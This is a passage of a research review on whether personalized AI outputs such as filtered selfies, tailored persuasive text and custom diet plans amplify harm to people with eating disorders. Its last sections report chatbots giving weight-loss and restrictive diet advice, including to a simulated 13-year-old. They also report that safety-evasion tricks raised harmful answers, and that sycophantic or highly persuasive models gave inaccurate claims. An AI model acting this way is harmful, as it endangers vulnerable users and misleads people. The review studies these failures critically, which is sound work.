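Recognition is the best supported of these steps. *Magic cosmetic fillers* (2024) describes a person's own face as a unique stimulus that shapes her sense of identity. *When the AI Self Becomes the Ideal Self* (Soman, Mishra and Chakladar, 2026) describes an experiment by Fiedler and colleagues in which 60 people saw realistic virtual bodies through augmented reality, which overlays computer graphics on a view of the real world. Participants identified more strongly with bodies made from scans of themselves than with generic ones, and judged the weight of their own virtual bodies more accurately.

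It is harder to establish whether users see the altered image as attainable. The photo shows the user's own hair, eyes and living room, so the remaining differences may look like things she could change. Many of them are not, because software can make changes that diet cannot, such as narrowing a jaw or lengthening a leg. The accounting students who read about an outstanding classmate felt better only if they still had time to match her. An altered photo might also make users feel better at first, then worse when months of effort have failed to make them look like it, but nobody seems to have followed users for long enough to find out.

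Comparison with an idealized image can widen the gap between a person's ideal and actual looks, either by raising the ideal or by lowering her view of her actual looks. In virtual makeup experiments described by Soman and colleagues, Javornik and colleagues measured both. In one experiment, the gap widened among people with high appearance self-esteem, mainly because they rated their actual attractiveness lower. In another, it narrowed among people with lower appearance self-esteem, because their ideal came down. Research on generic images would suggest the reverse, since it finds that people who already dislike their looks react worst. However, makeup is cheap and washes off, so a made-up face is a more realistic goal than a different body.

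The last two steps also do not always occur together. As in the research on transformation pictures, a person can want to change without feeling any worse. Soman and colleagues cover another study, in which Kumar and Agarwal interviewed 18 filter users. Some described envy and anxiety, while others felt inspired or more confident.

### A slimming filter on oneself and on someone else

*Digitally curated beauty*, an online experiment by Makenzie Schroeder and Elizabeth Behm-Morawitz, is the closest direct test of whether one's own altered face does more harm than a stranger's. In an interview for Dolan's *Social self-comparison* (2025), Schroeder said the idea came from a TikTok video of a woman who had used augmented reality to make her body look smaller. The woman called the result her ideal and said it motivated her to lose weight.

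Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz recruited 187 American social media users aged 19 to 66, of whom 156 were women, and randomly assigned them to three groups. 63 people used a phone app to apply a face-slimming filter to themselves, 79 watched a video of someone else using the same filter, and 45 applied to themselves a filter that only added a blue tint. Everyone then answered questions about their own bodies and about fat people.

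*Beauty filtered selfies are more damaging than filtered photos of others* (Reynolds, 2025) reports that people who had slimmed their own faces with a filter said they compared their real appearance with the image the most. They also reported more body dysmorphic thoughts (thoughts of being flawed and needing to look different) and a stronger desire to lose weight. They showed more self-objectification (valuing oneself mainly by how one's body looks to others) and were more likely to prefer the filtered picture to their real face. Watching a stranger use the filter had some of the same effects, but they were weaker. Anti-fat attitudes increased by 11% among people who used beauty filters, the only one of these effects for which Reynolds gives a size.

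Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz also tested which reactions could statistically account for the differences between groups. According to Soman and colleagues, comparison accounted for the effects on self-objectification, desire for weight loss and anti-fat attitudes, but not for the gap between people's current and ideal bodies. Body dysmorphic thoughts accounted for effects on every outcome, though mainly when the slimming filter was compared with the blue tint. That contrast shows how slimming affects people looking at themselves. Only the contrast with the video helps show whether it matters that the face is the user's own, and the evidence for body dysmorphic thoughts is weaker there.

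Even the result for comparison has a weakness, because the two groups answered different questions. People who saw their own faces answered questions about comparing themselves with their filtered image, while people who watched the video answered questions about comparing themselves with the person in it. People may find it easier to agree that they compared two pictures of themselves than to admit that they compared themselves with a stranger.

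The experiment has three of the four conditions needed to calculate amplification. The slimming filter on oneself is personalized and harmful, the blue tint on oneself is personalized and neutral, and the video of the stranger is generic and harmful. No group watched a stranger use a blue tint. Suppose, with invented scores, that body dysmorphic thoughts rose by 7 points after the slimming filter, 3 after the tint and 4 after the video:

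amplification = (7 − 3) − (4 − missing score) = missing score

If watching a stranger turn blue had no effect on scores, the amplification would be zero, even though people who slimmed their own faces scored far higher than anyone else. If watching a stranger turn blue raised scores by 2, the amplification would be 2.

A fourth group would not have solved the problem entirely, because people in the two self-image groups used a filter in an app, whereas those in the video group only watched. Controlling a slimming filter and seeing it respond to one's movements could strengthen its effect, largely regardless of whose face it alters. Researchers could separate the effect of using the filter from that of seeing one's own face by having some people watch a ready-made video of their own filtered face and others apply the filter to a stranger.

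The random assignment is also in doubt. Soman and colleagues could not tell how the researchers had carried it out or whether the groups were alike beforehand. The groups had 63, 79 and 45 people, which is more uneven than equal odds would usually produce. The researchers excluded participants who used the wrong filter, which may explain some of the imbalance, but people who follow instructions about a beauty app may differ from those who don't. The average participant was 36, and Schroeder told Dolan that the filter was "relatively subtle". A teenager with an eating disorder could react quite differently to seeing a thinner version of her whole body.

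### Idealized, accurate and playful images

Soman and colleagues published a systematic review of research on digital images of the self in October 2026. They screened 517 records and included eight studies, but classed only the filter experiment as a randomized experiment. They put Javornik and colleagues' virtual makeup experiments in a different category because the same report also included a survey. Their main conclusion is that distress occurs mostly with images that idealize the user, while accurate, playful or obviously artificial images tended to go with neutral or good outcomes.

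The best support for this conclusion comes from two surveys that each asked the same people about both kinds of image. Javornik and colleagues surveyed 536 British users of Instagram face filters. People who used filters more to present an ideal self accepted themselves less (a standardized coefficient of −0.27), while those who used them more to show their true self, or to turn into something else entirely, accepted themselves slightly more (about 0.15 for each). Caravelli and colleagues surveyed 340 students who used TikTok. Using filters that improved a face and using filters that made it look silly were both associated with greater concern about appearance, but when the researchers analyzed the two together, only the improving filters were still associated with it.

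The rest of the support is weaker than it looks, because the studies of accurate or artificial self-images mostly measured different things from the studies of idealized ones. Fiedler and colleagues studied whether people identified with a virtual body and how heavy they thought it was, so their experiment could not have detected much distress about appearance. Sinlapanuntakul and Zachry found that 32 people had higher self-esteem when they appeared in video calls as cartoon avatars than when they appeared as themselves (d = 1.05, a very large effect). But the avatars also hid their faces, so the difference may reflect relief at being hidden rather than comfort with being seen. Eight of the 32 also said that their avatar showed an ideal self, so the study did not cleanly test images that don't idealize.

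Surveys also leave open whether editing photos makes people dislike their faces, since people who already dislike their faces have more reason to edit their photos. *The effects of social media and photo editing applications on body image* found that young Australian women who edited their selfies more were also more dissatisfied with their bodies, but this association disappeared once the researchers accounted for self-esteem. Editing was still associated with fear of being judged and with acceptance of cosmetic surgery. *Appearance anxiety and appearance-management behaviors on Chinese social media*, which counted the use of beauty filters among those behaviours, reports evidence that anxiety and appearance management each predicted the other over time. If so, a vulnerable user's anxiety could lead them to use filters more, which could in turn make them more anxious.

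### When an improved face makes people feel better

The strongest evidence that idealized images of oneself are not simply harmful comes from a doctoral dissertation, *Magic Mirror, Magic Mirror, Am I Attractive* (Niu, 2021). Niu randomly assigned 150 female students at a Chinese university to look at themselves on a tablet through either an ordinary camera or a popular beauty filter. The filter smoothed their skin, slimmed their faces, enlarged their eyes and added light makeup. Niu told them they were helping to evaluate a selfie app and did not mention the filter, though 93% of those who had it noticed it.

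Students who saw the improved version felt better about their appearance than those who saw the ordinary one (by about a third of a standard deviation) and were in a better mood (by about four-tenths). These benefits are about as large as the harms that meta-analyses find from idealized pictures of other people. The benefits look like what Mussweiler calls assimilation, with the students seeing the improved face as their own.

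Niu also measured implicit self-esteem, using a sorting task that times how quickly people associate themselves with pleasant words. It fell in both groups, and it fell further among the students who had seen the improved face. But these students had started with higher scores, so more of their fall may have been a return to their usual level, and the groups did not clearly differ afterwards once Niu adjusted for starting scores. The larger fall therefore may not mean that a less conscious part of their self-regard suffered even as they felt prettier.

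Students who noticed more enhancement felt better about their looks and were in a better mood. Niu had predicted that those who noticed the least would benefit most, since a small improvement is more attainable. She also expected larger benefits among students who thought that beauty can be changed, but found no such difference. However, 93% of the students thought so, which left few others to compare them with.

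These results do not necessarily contradict those of the slimming filter experiment, because the two studies measured different things. Niu's students rated how attractive they felt just after seeing a flattering version of themselves on screen, and she dropped two questions about body size and shape because she was studying the face. Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz asked people whether they wanted to lose weight. A woman could enjoy seeing her improved face and still conclude that she should be thinner.

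### Images made by generative models

Most of this research used filters, which alter a face by fixed rules, rather than newer image models. *Filtering Trust* (2026) states that virtually no research exists on the psychological effects of viewing AI-generated pictures of people. In the study, 296 women viewed ten AI-generated images of influencers, and their body satisfaction fell whether or not the researchers had told them about the role of AI. Knowing that a picture is artificial therefore may not protect the viewer, which matters for altered selfies because people nearly always know that their own have been altered.

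*Generative AI-assisted self-visualization and self-concept clarity* (Guan, 2026) describes a randomized experiment on generated images of the self. One group wrote about their own character, values or plans, then looked for a minute at a picture that an image model made from the description. A second group did the same for a fictional person, and a third only looked at a ready-made image. Afterwards, the first group had slightly clearer and more consistent beliefs about who they were (d between 0.21 and 0.27), and the difference remained two or three days later. They felt no more discomfort than the others.

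The experiment shows that a generated self-image is not upsetting in itself, at least for adults who already use such tools. It reveals little about body image, because Guan did not measure it and nobody uploaded a photo. A clearer sense of self is also not always a benefit, since someone may have a very clear sense of self that rests on being thin and disciplined.

*Impact of artificial intelligence-generated self-images on children's body image development* (López López, Jiménez Arriaga and Miranda García, 2026) reports a survey of 302 Mexican children aged 6 to 12 who used filters, avatar makers or similar tools at least weekly. Greater use correlated with lower body satisfaction (r = −0.42). Average satisfaction was 3.0 among the children with the least exposure and 2.1 among those with the most, who used the tools for over three hours a day. Children whose parents supervised this use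 and talked about it tended to be more satisfied (r = 0.31).

The study can't establish that the images caused this correlation, though a correlation of that size would be alarming if they did. The researchers questioned each child only once, so children who were already unhappy may have sought out the tools. They did not record total screen time, puberty or family income, any of which could affect both measures. Their exposure scale also included how much children liked and identified with the generated image, which partly depends on how children see themselves. The size of the difference is uncertain too, because the averages and spreads they report for the three exposure groups imply an effect about twice as strong as the one in their statistical test.

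None of the eight studies in Soman and colleagues' review randomly assigned people to see an idealized body generated from their own photo and then measured how they felt about their real body. The review mentions a newer experiment on beauty filters, by Dietel and Vocks, that used pictures of participants' own faces and of other people's. That experiment is closer to the four-condition design, but it used faces rather than bodies.

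### Goal bodies, ratings and personal thinspiration

Some tools deliberately show users an ideal version of themselves to motivate them. *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (He, Ding et al., 2026) describes one for exercise. The researchers filmed six people with different "ideal" body types performing exercises well. Each participant chose the body they wanted and watched it exercise with their own face on it.

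In a one-week trial with 28 people, those who watched the videos improved their performance more than a control group. Encouragement in a cloned version of the participant's own voice had no significant effect. A four-week trial with 31 people found that the videos kept performance higher, though improvement slowed after two weeks. Participants said in interviews that they had got used to the videos, and He and colleagues concluded that participants had by then internalized the ideal as a goal.

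Such a tool should work this way for most people who want to exercise more, but the same effect could be very harmful to someone with an eating disorder. The picture's novelty wears off, but the goal remains. In a trial that measured only performance, compulsive exercise would count as a success. The experiment was small and was not designed to study eating disorders, but it is the clearest evidence that putting a person's face on an ideal body can change how that person behaves.

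The experts whom Winecoff and Klyman interviewed worried that this could escalate. Patients often lower their goals as they lose weight. A magazine photo of a thin model does not change, but an image generator can start from the patient's latest photo and show her a thinner body every time, so she never reaches the one in the picture. The experts also expected some patients to generate larger versions of themselves as a warning. Ashley Moskovich, a psychologist at Duke University, called such pictures "reverse triggers". A safeguard that detected only emaciated bodies would not block them.

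Winecoff and Klyman's taxonomy also includes outputs that rate a user's attractiveness. A face-rating app doesn't show users an ideal image, but a user who receives a 6 can still see that they fall short of a 10. A machine's score may be especially persuasive because it seems to be an objective measure of attractiveness, which people otherwise lack, even though it may change with the lighting. An app that also lists which features lowered the score gives the user specific flaws to check. These are reasons for concern about ratings and personal thinspiration, not measured effects.

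### Body dysmorphic disorder

Checking for flaws is a central symptom of body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with defects in one's appearance that others barely notice or cannot see. Doctors have described patients who ask for cosmetic procedures to look like their filtered selfies. *The Impact of Social Media on Health Behaviors, a Systematic Review* discusses this as "Snapchat dysmorphia". Others use the term "filter dysmorphia", but *Body-technology interfaces* cautions that researchers have not validated it as a condition distinct from body dysmorphic disorder or from ordinary dissatisfaction with appearance.

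With a filtered selfie, such a patient can ask a surgeon for a specific result, but surgery seldom solves the problem. According to *Chasing Digital Perfection in a Filtered World*, 75% of patients with the disorder remain dissatisfied after cosmetic procedures, and 16% report that their symptoms get worse. The distress evidently does not depend on the feature the patient wanted to fix, so making her face look more like the filtered version is unlikely to cure her.

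It is plausible that filters worsen an existing preoccupation with appearance, but there is much less evidence that they create one. In Caravelli and colleagues' survey, 18% of the students scored above a clinical cut-off for probable body dysmorphic disorder or an eating disorder, but all of them used TikTok, so the survey offers no comparison with non-users. In the slimming filter experiment, participants without a diagnosis had more body dysmorphic thoughts within minutes. However, a passing thought that one's face is too wide is common, while people with the disorder have such thoughts for hours a day.

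### Images of the self that help

Therapists treat body dysmorphic disorder partly with mirror exposure, in which a patient looks at the reflection of her whole body for a long time while a therapist guides her attention. In *Repeated Mirror Exposure in Individuals With Body Dysmorphic Symptoms*, Schoenenberg and Martin (2026) had 50 women, 23 of them with elevated symptoms, do this twice for about half an hour. Body satisfaction fell during the exposure, but from the first session to the second it improved and negative feelings eased. The study had no comparison group without a mirror, so some of the improvement may have come from knowing what to expect.

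Short experiments can mislead researchers about these effects. The women felt worse at first when they saw an accurate image of themselves, but better later. Niu found that a flattering image made students feel better at first, but she did not test them again. Researchers who measured only the first few minutes would have recommended the filter and advised against the treatment.

An image of the user can help her without being accurate. He et al. describe earlier systems that show people as they might look in old age, to make distant consequences feel real, and conversational "future selves" that have reduced anxiety and strengthened people's sense of connection with the person they will become. Like idealized images, these present a gap between the user's present self and a possible one. But they mostly add age or competence to her picture of herself, and she does not need a different body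 to close the gap.

Some therapists also use altered images of patients' bodies to treat anorexia. In virtual reality, the patient sees an avatar with her own measurements, and the therapist enlarges it in steps towards a healthy size so that her fear of gaining weight can subside. The image may be almost identical to the "reverse trigger" that worried Winecoff and Klyman's experts, a picture of the patient with a larger body. A patient who generates that picture alone can look at it for a few seconds, feel horrified and resolve to eat less, whereas in treatment a therapist who understands her fear stays with her as she keeps looking until the horror fades.

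## Text written for one person: persuasion, self-relevance and implied judgement

Chatbots mostly produce text, which can be personal to very different degrees. A chatbot might put the user's name above advice that would suit anyone, or it might choose every argument to fit what she has told it about herself. Psychologists studied both kinds long before chatbots existed, and they also studied the more basic question of whether people remember words better when the words are about them.

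### Memory for words about oneself

In 1977, Rogers, Kuiper and Kirker showed people a series of words and asked one question about each word's appearance (whether it was in capital letters), sound or meaning. Psychologists already knew that people remember a word better after thinking about its meaning than about its look or sound. Rogers and his colleagues added a new question, whether the word described the participant, and people remembered these words best, a result known as the self-reference effect.

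Symons and Johnson (1997), in *The Self-Reference Effect in Memory*, pooled 129 comparisons from experiments of this kind. Relating words to oneself improved memory by 0.65 standard deviations compared with thinking about their meaning, but by only 0.35 compared with relating them to another person. The advantage shrank to 0.20 when the other person was someone the participant knew intimately, such as their mother.

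Symons and Johnson attribute the effect to ordinary memory processes. People know a great deal about themselves and use that knowledge constantly. Someone who asks herself whether she is stubborn will connect the word with particular events, such as a quarrel with her sister, and group it with other words that describe her. Each connection gives her another way to recall the word later.

People can remember a word better when it is linked to them, even if they don't judge whether it describes them. Kim and Philipps (2026) found in *The self-specificity of the incidental self-reference effect* that participants remembered words merely paired with themselves better than words paired with someone close to them. Participants rated the close person as equally familiar but less relevant to themselves, so relevance seems to matter more than familiarity. Wong, Navangul and colleagues (2024) found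 in *The role of attention* that the effect shrank when people had to divide their attention, so a user who half-reads an answer may remember little of it, however personal it is.

Most of these experiments used lists of single words, and Symons and Johnson left out studies of continuous prose, so the results don't directly show that people remember a chatbot's personal paragraph better than a generic one. But the effect was larger for words that describe character than for nouns. When thinking about oneself was compared with thinking about another person, the effect size was 0.53 for character words and only 0.03 for nouns. A chatbot that calls a user undisciplined is using the kind of word she is likely to remember, whether or not she believes it.

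### Tailored health advice

In communication research, tailoring means fitting a message to one recipient's measured traits. The elaboration likelihood model, which Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) describe in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, gives one reason to expect tailoring to work. In this model, people sometimes weigh arguments carefully and sometimes rely on superficial cues, and careful thought should change their minds more and for longer. A smoker may skim a leaflet about lung disease but study a letter that mentions his own cough. Careful thought can also lead him to counterarguments, so tailoring may not help a weak argument.

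Tailoring has a small average effect on behaviour. In *Does tailoring matter?* (2007), Noar, Benac and Harris pooled 57 studies of printed health materials with 58,454 participants and found a correlation of 0.074 between tailoring and behaviour change, equivalent to a d of about 0.15.

Results for smoking are similar. *Study protocol for iQuit in Practice* cites a later analysis of 32 studies of computer-tailored programmes that found an effect of 0.16. At the last follow-up, 20% of people who received tailored material had quit, compared with 14% of those who did not. But some of this comparison group had only answered questions and received no advice, so part of the difference may come from getting any advice rather than from the tailoring.

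This problem is clearest in research on exercise. *A systematic review of three approaches for constructing physical activity messages* covers 12 studies of tailoring. Tailored messages increased activity in all six studies that compared them with no message or an unrelated one, but in only one of the six that compared them with generic advice to exercise. In three more of those six, the results favoured tailoring but were not statistically significant, so some studies may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. An earlier review, *How effective is tailored print communication?*, reports more favourable results. Tailored print changed behaviour more than similar untailored print in six of eight comparisons, and people were consistently more likely to read and remember it.

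*Tailored Web-Based Smoking Interventions and Reduced Attrition* cites a review in which interactive, tailored web programmes for smokers did better than inactive alternatives such as a printed guide, but no better than active ones such as counselling. Counsellors also adapt what they say to each person, so the second comparison is partly between two forms of personalization.

### Persuasion by language models

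Researchers used to tailor messages by writing many versions in advance, but a language model can write a new one for each reader in seconds. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this, with seven small studies and 1,788 people. The last study used earlier questionnaires to identify the most pronounced personality trait of each of 297 people, then had ChatGPT write each person an advertisement for a weekend in Rome that suited that trait. The version for disorganized people invited them to sleep in and forget about schedules.

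One group saw a personalized advertisement for a trip first, and another saw a generic one first. The personalized group rated their advertisement as more effective (by about 0.3 standard deviations) and said they would spend $117 more on the trip. A similarly personalized advertisement for trainers had no clear advantage.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate a social or political question for ten minutes with either another person or GPT-4. Half of the opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher against GPT-4 with this information than against a human without it.

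That comparison changes both the opponent and the information. The original paper also reported that GPT-4 with personal information significantly outperformed GPT-4 without it. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew this claim in *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. The corrected estimate is 49% higher odds with personal information, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% lower to 128% higher. With about 150 people in each group, the experiment could not distinguish a large benefit of personalization from none.

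Larger experiments on political opinions have found small benefits from tailoring messages, or none. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found that GPT-4's messages persuaded people, but those tailored to the reader were not significantly better than generic ones. Argyle and colleagues found the same in two experiments with 1,862 and 1,819 Americans, one about immigration and one about schools. Every kind of message moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and the experiments were large enough to detect a 2-point advantage from tailoring.

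*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most precise estimate of personalization's effect on persuasion, from experiments with 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. The researchers personalized the conversations in three ways. The simplest was to give the model the participant's starting opinion and their explanation of it. The other two used personal data, one to train the model and the other to predict which of several possible replies would most persuade the participant.

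Personalization increased persuasion by 0.43 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no personalization method added more than one point. Simply instructing the model to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.34 points, and telling it to focus on facts and evidence added another 2.29. The stated facts were often wrong, and the most persuasive models and prompts tended to produce the least accurate claims. For political persuasion, then, the amount of information in an argument mattered much more than personalization.

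Pooling studies does not yet settle whether personalization makes AI-generated text more persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its literature review that explicitly used personalization.

### Why the results differ

One reason is that researchers measured different things. Matz and colleagues mostly asked people how persuasive they found a message, whereas the political experiments compared people's opinions after reading with their earlier opinions or with a control group's. Someone can like an advertisement that suits her without changing her mind. Even in Matz and colleagues' studies, the effects tended to be weaker on how much people would pay than on their ratings. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a similar gap in experiments on charitable giving, where changing a chatbot's emotional language or personality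 affected trust and empathy but not consistently donations.

The models also had different information. Teeny and Matz argued that Hackenburg and Margetts had found no benefit from tailoring because they used ten simple demographic facts instead of psychological traits. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) answered that such facts strongly predict political attitudes and are what campaigns actually have. But they agreed that GPT-4 had done little to tailor its messages.

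Argyle and colleagues similarly found that their model's tailored and generic messages differed in presentation but had largely the same core arguments. These experiments may therefore show the effects of weak tailoring. The newest models tested date from early 2025, and an assistant that has stored months of conversations can draw on far more than ten facts.

Even the "generic" condition in a conversation is slightly personalized. In the British experiments, a model without personal data still talked with each participant for about nine minutes and could respond to their objections. The 0.43 points are what personal data added to that. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, but they also gave the model more room for facts, and Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for conversation. It is uncertain how much of the gain came from responding to the individual.

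Tailoring can make a message more persuasive only if different people respond to different arguments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one argument moves 80% of people by 10 points and the other 20% by only 2, while a second argument would move the smaller group by 10. Sending everyone the first argument moves people by 8.4 points on average. Matching each person to the better argument raises the average to 10, so tailoring adds only 1.6 points overall but 8 points for the smaller group. As with idealized images, a small average effect could therefore hide a large effect on a few people. Persuasion experiments about immigration or school policy cannot show whether vulnerable users are among them.

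### Content that only seems personal

A reader may not notice that a text fits her, and she may think a generic text is about her. Researchers separate real fit from perceived fit with placebo tailoring, adding personal details to a text but giving everyone the same advice.

Webb (2005), in *Do Expectancies Influence Outcomes for Tailored Smoking Cessation Messages?*, randomly assigned 205 smokers to receive either a standard booklet about quitting or one that appeared highly personalized. Smokers who got the personalized-looking booklet rated it more highly, thought about it more, felt readier to quit and made more progress towards quitting. Some smokers first received a letter that raised their expectations of the kind of booklet they were about to get. The letters also had positive effects on ratings, thought and readiness, but Webb does not report a similar effect on progress.

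Believing that something is personal can affect people even when there is no text to read. In *Presenting a sham treatment as personalised increases the placebo effect*, researchers applied painful heat to the forearms of 102 adults and pretended to relieve the pain with an inactive machine. They told some participants that the machine was adjusted to their genetics and physiology, and others that it worked for people in general. In the main part of the experiment, with 85 people, those who believed it was adjusted to them reported somewhat more relief.

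Apparent personalization can also backfire. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of donation appeals, some written for a demographic group the reader did not belong to. These mismatched appeals raised less than generic ones in both studies, but correctly matched appeals raised more than generic ones in only one. Webb's booklets avoided this problem because their advice was general enough to suit any smoker.

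A chatbot can produce the same effect by opening with "based on what you've told me" and then giving the advice it would give anyone. A safety rule based only on how much personal data the model had used would treat this answer as generic, although the user might take it as seriously as a personal one. Telling people how a message was made may not change its effect much. Matz and colleagues told some participants that an AI had written the advertisements to suit particular personalities, and this did not clearly weaken or strengthen people's preference for advertisements that matched their own personality.

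### What a targeted message implies about its reader

A woman who passes a poster for a slimming club has no reason to think anyone chose it for her. If the same advertisement appears on her phone after a week of searching for recipes, she may wonder what the advertiser thinks of her. She can draw a conclusion just from receiving it, whatever its wording.

In *An Audience of One*, Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016) found across four studies that people who knew an advertiser had chosen an advertisement because of their online behaviour came to see themselves as more like the person it seemed to be for. In one experiment, described in Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself*, people felt more environmentally conscious after receiving a targeted advertisement for a "green" product. Their new view of themselves then affected whether they intended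 to buy the product and other behaviour consistent with that view.

Summers and colleagues call such an advertisement an implied social label. The Conversation's *Online ads know who you are but can they change you too* compares it with explicit labels, citing an older finding that people described as charitable after donating were more likely to donate again. People tend to act in line with how they see themselves, which depends partly on what others tell them.

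The effect occurs only if people realize that the advertisement reflects their own behaviour and the label fits what they have done. Chatbots with memory could easily meet both conditions. If a user has asked several times about the calories in her lunch and the chatbot later suggests a lighter dinner without her asking, she may take this as a judgement that she needs to lose weight. She would be less likely to draw that conclusion from the same suggestion in a magazine. Face-rating tools state such judgements openly, but she may find it harder to argue with one that a chatbot only implies.

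This is still an extrapolation from advertising. The labels in the published examples, such as "environmentally conscious" and "sophisticated", are flattering, and most people probably accept compliments more readily than criticism. Someone who dislikes her body might accept criticism of it just as readily, because it matches what she already thinks. The same process could also help her if a chatbot consistently treated her as someone who is recovering and referred to things she has done to recover, which might strengthen that view of herself.

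### From smokers and voters to vulnerable users

The participants in these experiments were mostly students, smokers trying to quit and adults recruited online. Matz and colleagues did not tailor any messages to neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel distressed, because messages written for calm people tend to appeal to anxious people too. That was sensible for a study of advertising, but it leaves out the trait that seems most relevant to vulnerability.

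Symons and Johnson cite research that found the self-reference effect in people with and without depression, so there is some reason to think that vulnerable users also remember personal remarks better. On persuasion, *Framing Effects of Cognitive Behavioural Therapy for Depression* reports that descriptions of a therapy were no more credible or acceptable when they matched people's beliefs about what causes depression. The researchers suggest that they tailored the descriptions in too few ways to engage people.

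The outcomes these experiments measure are a bigger problem than their samples. Persuasion experiments measure whether people move towards a view they did not fully hold. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the effect was larger among people who initially disagreed (15.2 points, against 9.4 overall). A woman with anorexia who is already certain that she should be thinner has almost no room to move on such a scale. If a chatbot agrees with her, as sycophantic models tend to do, the experiment would record no persuasion, even if she left the conversation more determined to act on that belief.

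The smoking studies are more informative here because they measured what people did over weeks or months. They suggest that a text that is personal, or seems personal, can help people act on a wish they already have. Many smokers already want to quit, just as many people with eating disorders already want to lose weight, so such a text might work in much the same way for a harmful goal. But quitting is hard and most smokers fail even with help, while someone with an active eating disorder may need very little encouragement to lose weight. The small average effect in smokers is therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect in people with eating disorders.

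Most of these experiments also lack the neutral conditions needed to calculate amplification. This omission matters less for opinions about immigration than it would for body image.

Giving patients harmful advice to fill this gap in the evidence would be unethical, but researchers could test placebo tailoring with good advice. They could give people recovering from an eating disorder the same supportive text, add personal details for half of them, and compare how well the two groups remembered, believed and followed it. A large difference would show that personal framing makes text more powerful for this group. It would not prove the same for harmful text, which patients might resist more or less than supportive text.

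## Diet and exercise plans fitted to the user's goals

Someone who already wants to lose weight needs no persuasion from a chatbot, but she still has to choose meals, shop for them, fit exercise around school or work, and decide every day whether to carry on. Many people give up. A chatbot can do most of the planning in seconds. If she says she wants to be thinner by July, it can list what to eat each day.

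A diet or exercise plan gives a user specific steps to follow, whereas an altered photo shows her a goal and an argument gives her reasons to pursue it. She may follow one plan for weeks and consult it at every meal, so counting harmful answers would understate how often the plan affects her.

A magazine diet fits most readers badly. It may require an oven, a free hour in the morning or a liking for fish, and each mismatch is a reason to stop. A chatbot can remove these obstacles if the user describes her routine, and it can revise the plan whenever she asks. This helps most people, who can get an easier plan after a bad week. But a user with an eating disorder may ask for a stricter plan after keeping to the current one, and she can do so without anyone who knows her seeing the request.

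Research on ordinary users suggests that these features work. *Perceptions of Dietary mHealth Apps Among Adolescents* cites a review in which goal setting, personalization and self-monitoring (recording what one eats) encouraged people to use diet apps. It also cites an analysis of 122 diet and exercise programmes for adults, in which self-monitoring explained more of the variation in results than any other technique. *Artificial Intelligence Applications to Personalized Dietary Recommendations* covers nine studies that compared AI-recommended diets with other diets, six of which found significantly better clinical outcomes with AI. In another study of an AI-recommended diet, 152 of 209 patients with type 2 diabetes were in remission after a year. Like the tailored texts for smokers, these features could also help users pursue a harmful goal.

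### When the goal is a symptom

Assistants usually take the user's goal as given and look for a good way to reach it, whereas a dietitian who met the user might question the goal itself. If the goal comes from an eating disorder, the qualities that usually make a plan good make it more dangerous. A plan that suits the user's kitchen, leaves them satisfied with the answer and is easy to keep to will harm them more than a clumsy one they abandon within days.

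The clinicians consulted for *Food Noise & False Safety* had seen teenagers and young adults use chatbots for guidance, especially early in an eating disorder. One therapist compared the chatbots to an "instructional magazine". Stephanie Kile, a dietitian at the American treatment programme Equip, said in Science News Explores' *AI may be giving teens bad diet advice* that some of her patients accept that her advice is sound but think it does not apply to them, so they "side with the chatbot". She finds that talking through these doubts often increases their trust in her. These are clinicians' impressions of people who reached treatment, so they can't show how often chatbots make anyone worse.

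The best-known failure of this kind involved Tessa, a chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, offered to teach coping skills to people with eating problems. Researchers had designed Tessa to give prewritten replies, but the company that ran it later added generative AI. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder, publicized weight-loss advice that Tessa had given her, and the charity took the chatbot offline. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that tests online platforms, noted that year that Tessa had recommended counting calories.

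Weight-loss programmes routinely give this advice, which is a form of the self-monitoring that did so well in the analysis of 122 programmes. It was harmful here because of who was likely to receive it. Tessa did not need a photo or a stored history to give it, so the episode is not evidence that personalization amplifies harm. If anything, the advice was not personal enough, because it took no account of the most important fact about users, which they had already disclosed by opening a chatbot on an eating disorder charity's website.

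### Plans that users should not get

The Center for Countering Digital Hate has twice tested whether general-purpose chatbots will help users pursue disordered eating when asked. In 2023 it wrote 20 requests, based on research and on material from eating disorder forums, and gave them to ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Snapchat's My AI. Of the 60 answers, 23% contained harmful content. The share rose to 67% when the testers added known tricks for getting around safety features. Without the tricks, My AI gave no harmful answers and encouraged users to see a doctor.

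These systems are now several generations old, so the test is mainly of historical interest. But it also found that people on a forum with over 500,000 users were already sharing AI-written diet plans. One looked forward to making "so much personalized thinspo" once image generators got better at faces, so at least some users wanted personalization for this purpose.

For the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers opened accounts on ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for three invented 13-year-olds. One of them, Sophie, was unhappy with her appearance and fixated on weight loss. Within 20 minutes of registration, ChatGPT gave Sophie's account a dangerously restrictive diet plan. Associated Press journalists reviewed more than three hours of ChatGPT's conversations with the three accounts and found that it typically gave a warning and then a detailed, personalized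 plan, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025).

The researchers also sent all 60 prompts, which covered self-harm and drugs as well as eating disorders, to the same model 20 times each. They judged 53% of the 1,200 responses harmful. Almost half of the harmful responses (297 of 638) suggested a next step, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate gives customized diet plans as an example. The model could therefore offer such a plan to a user who had not asked for one.

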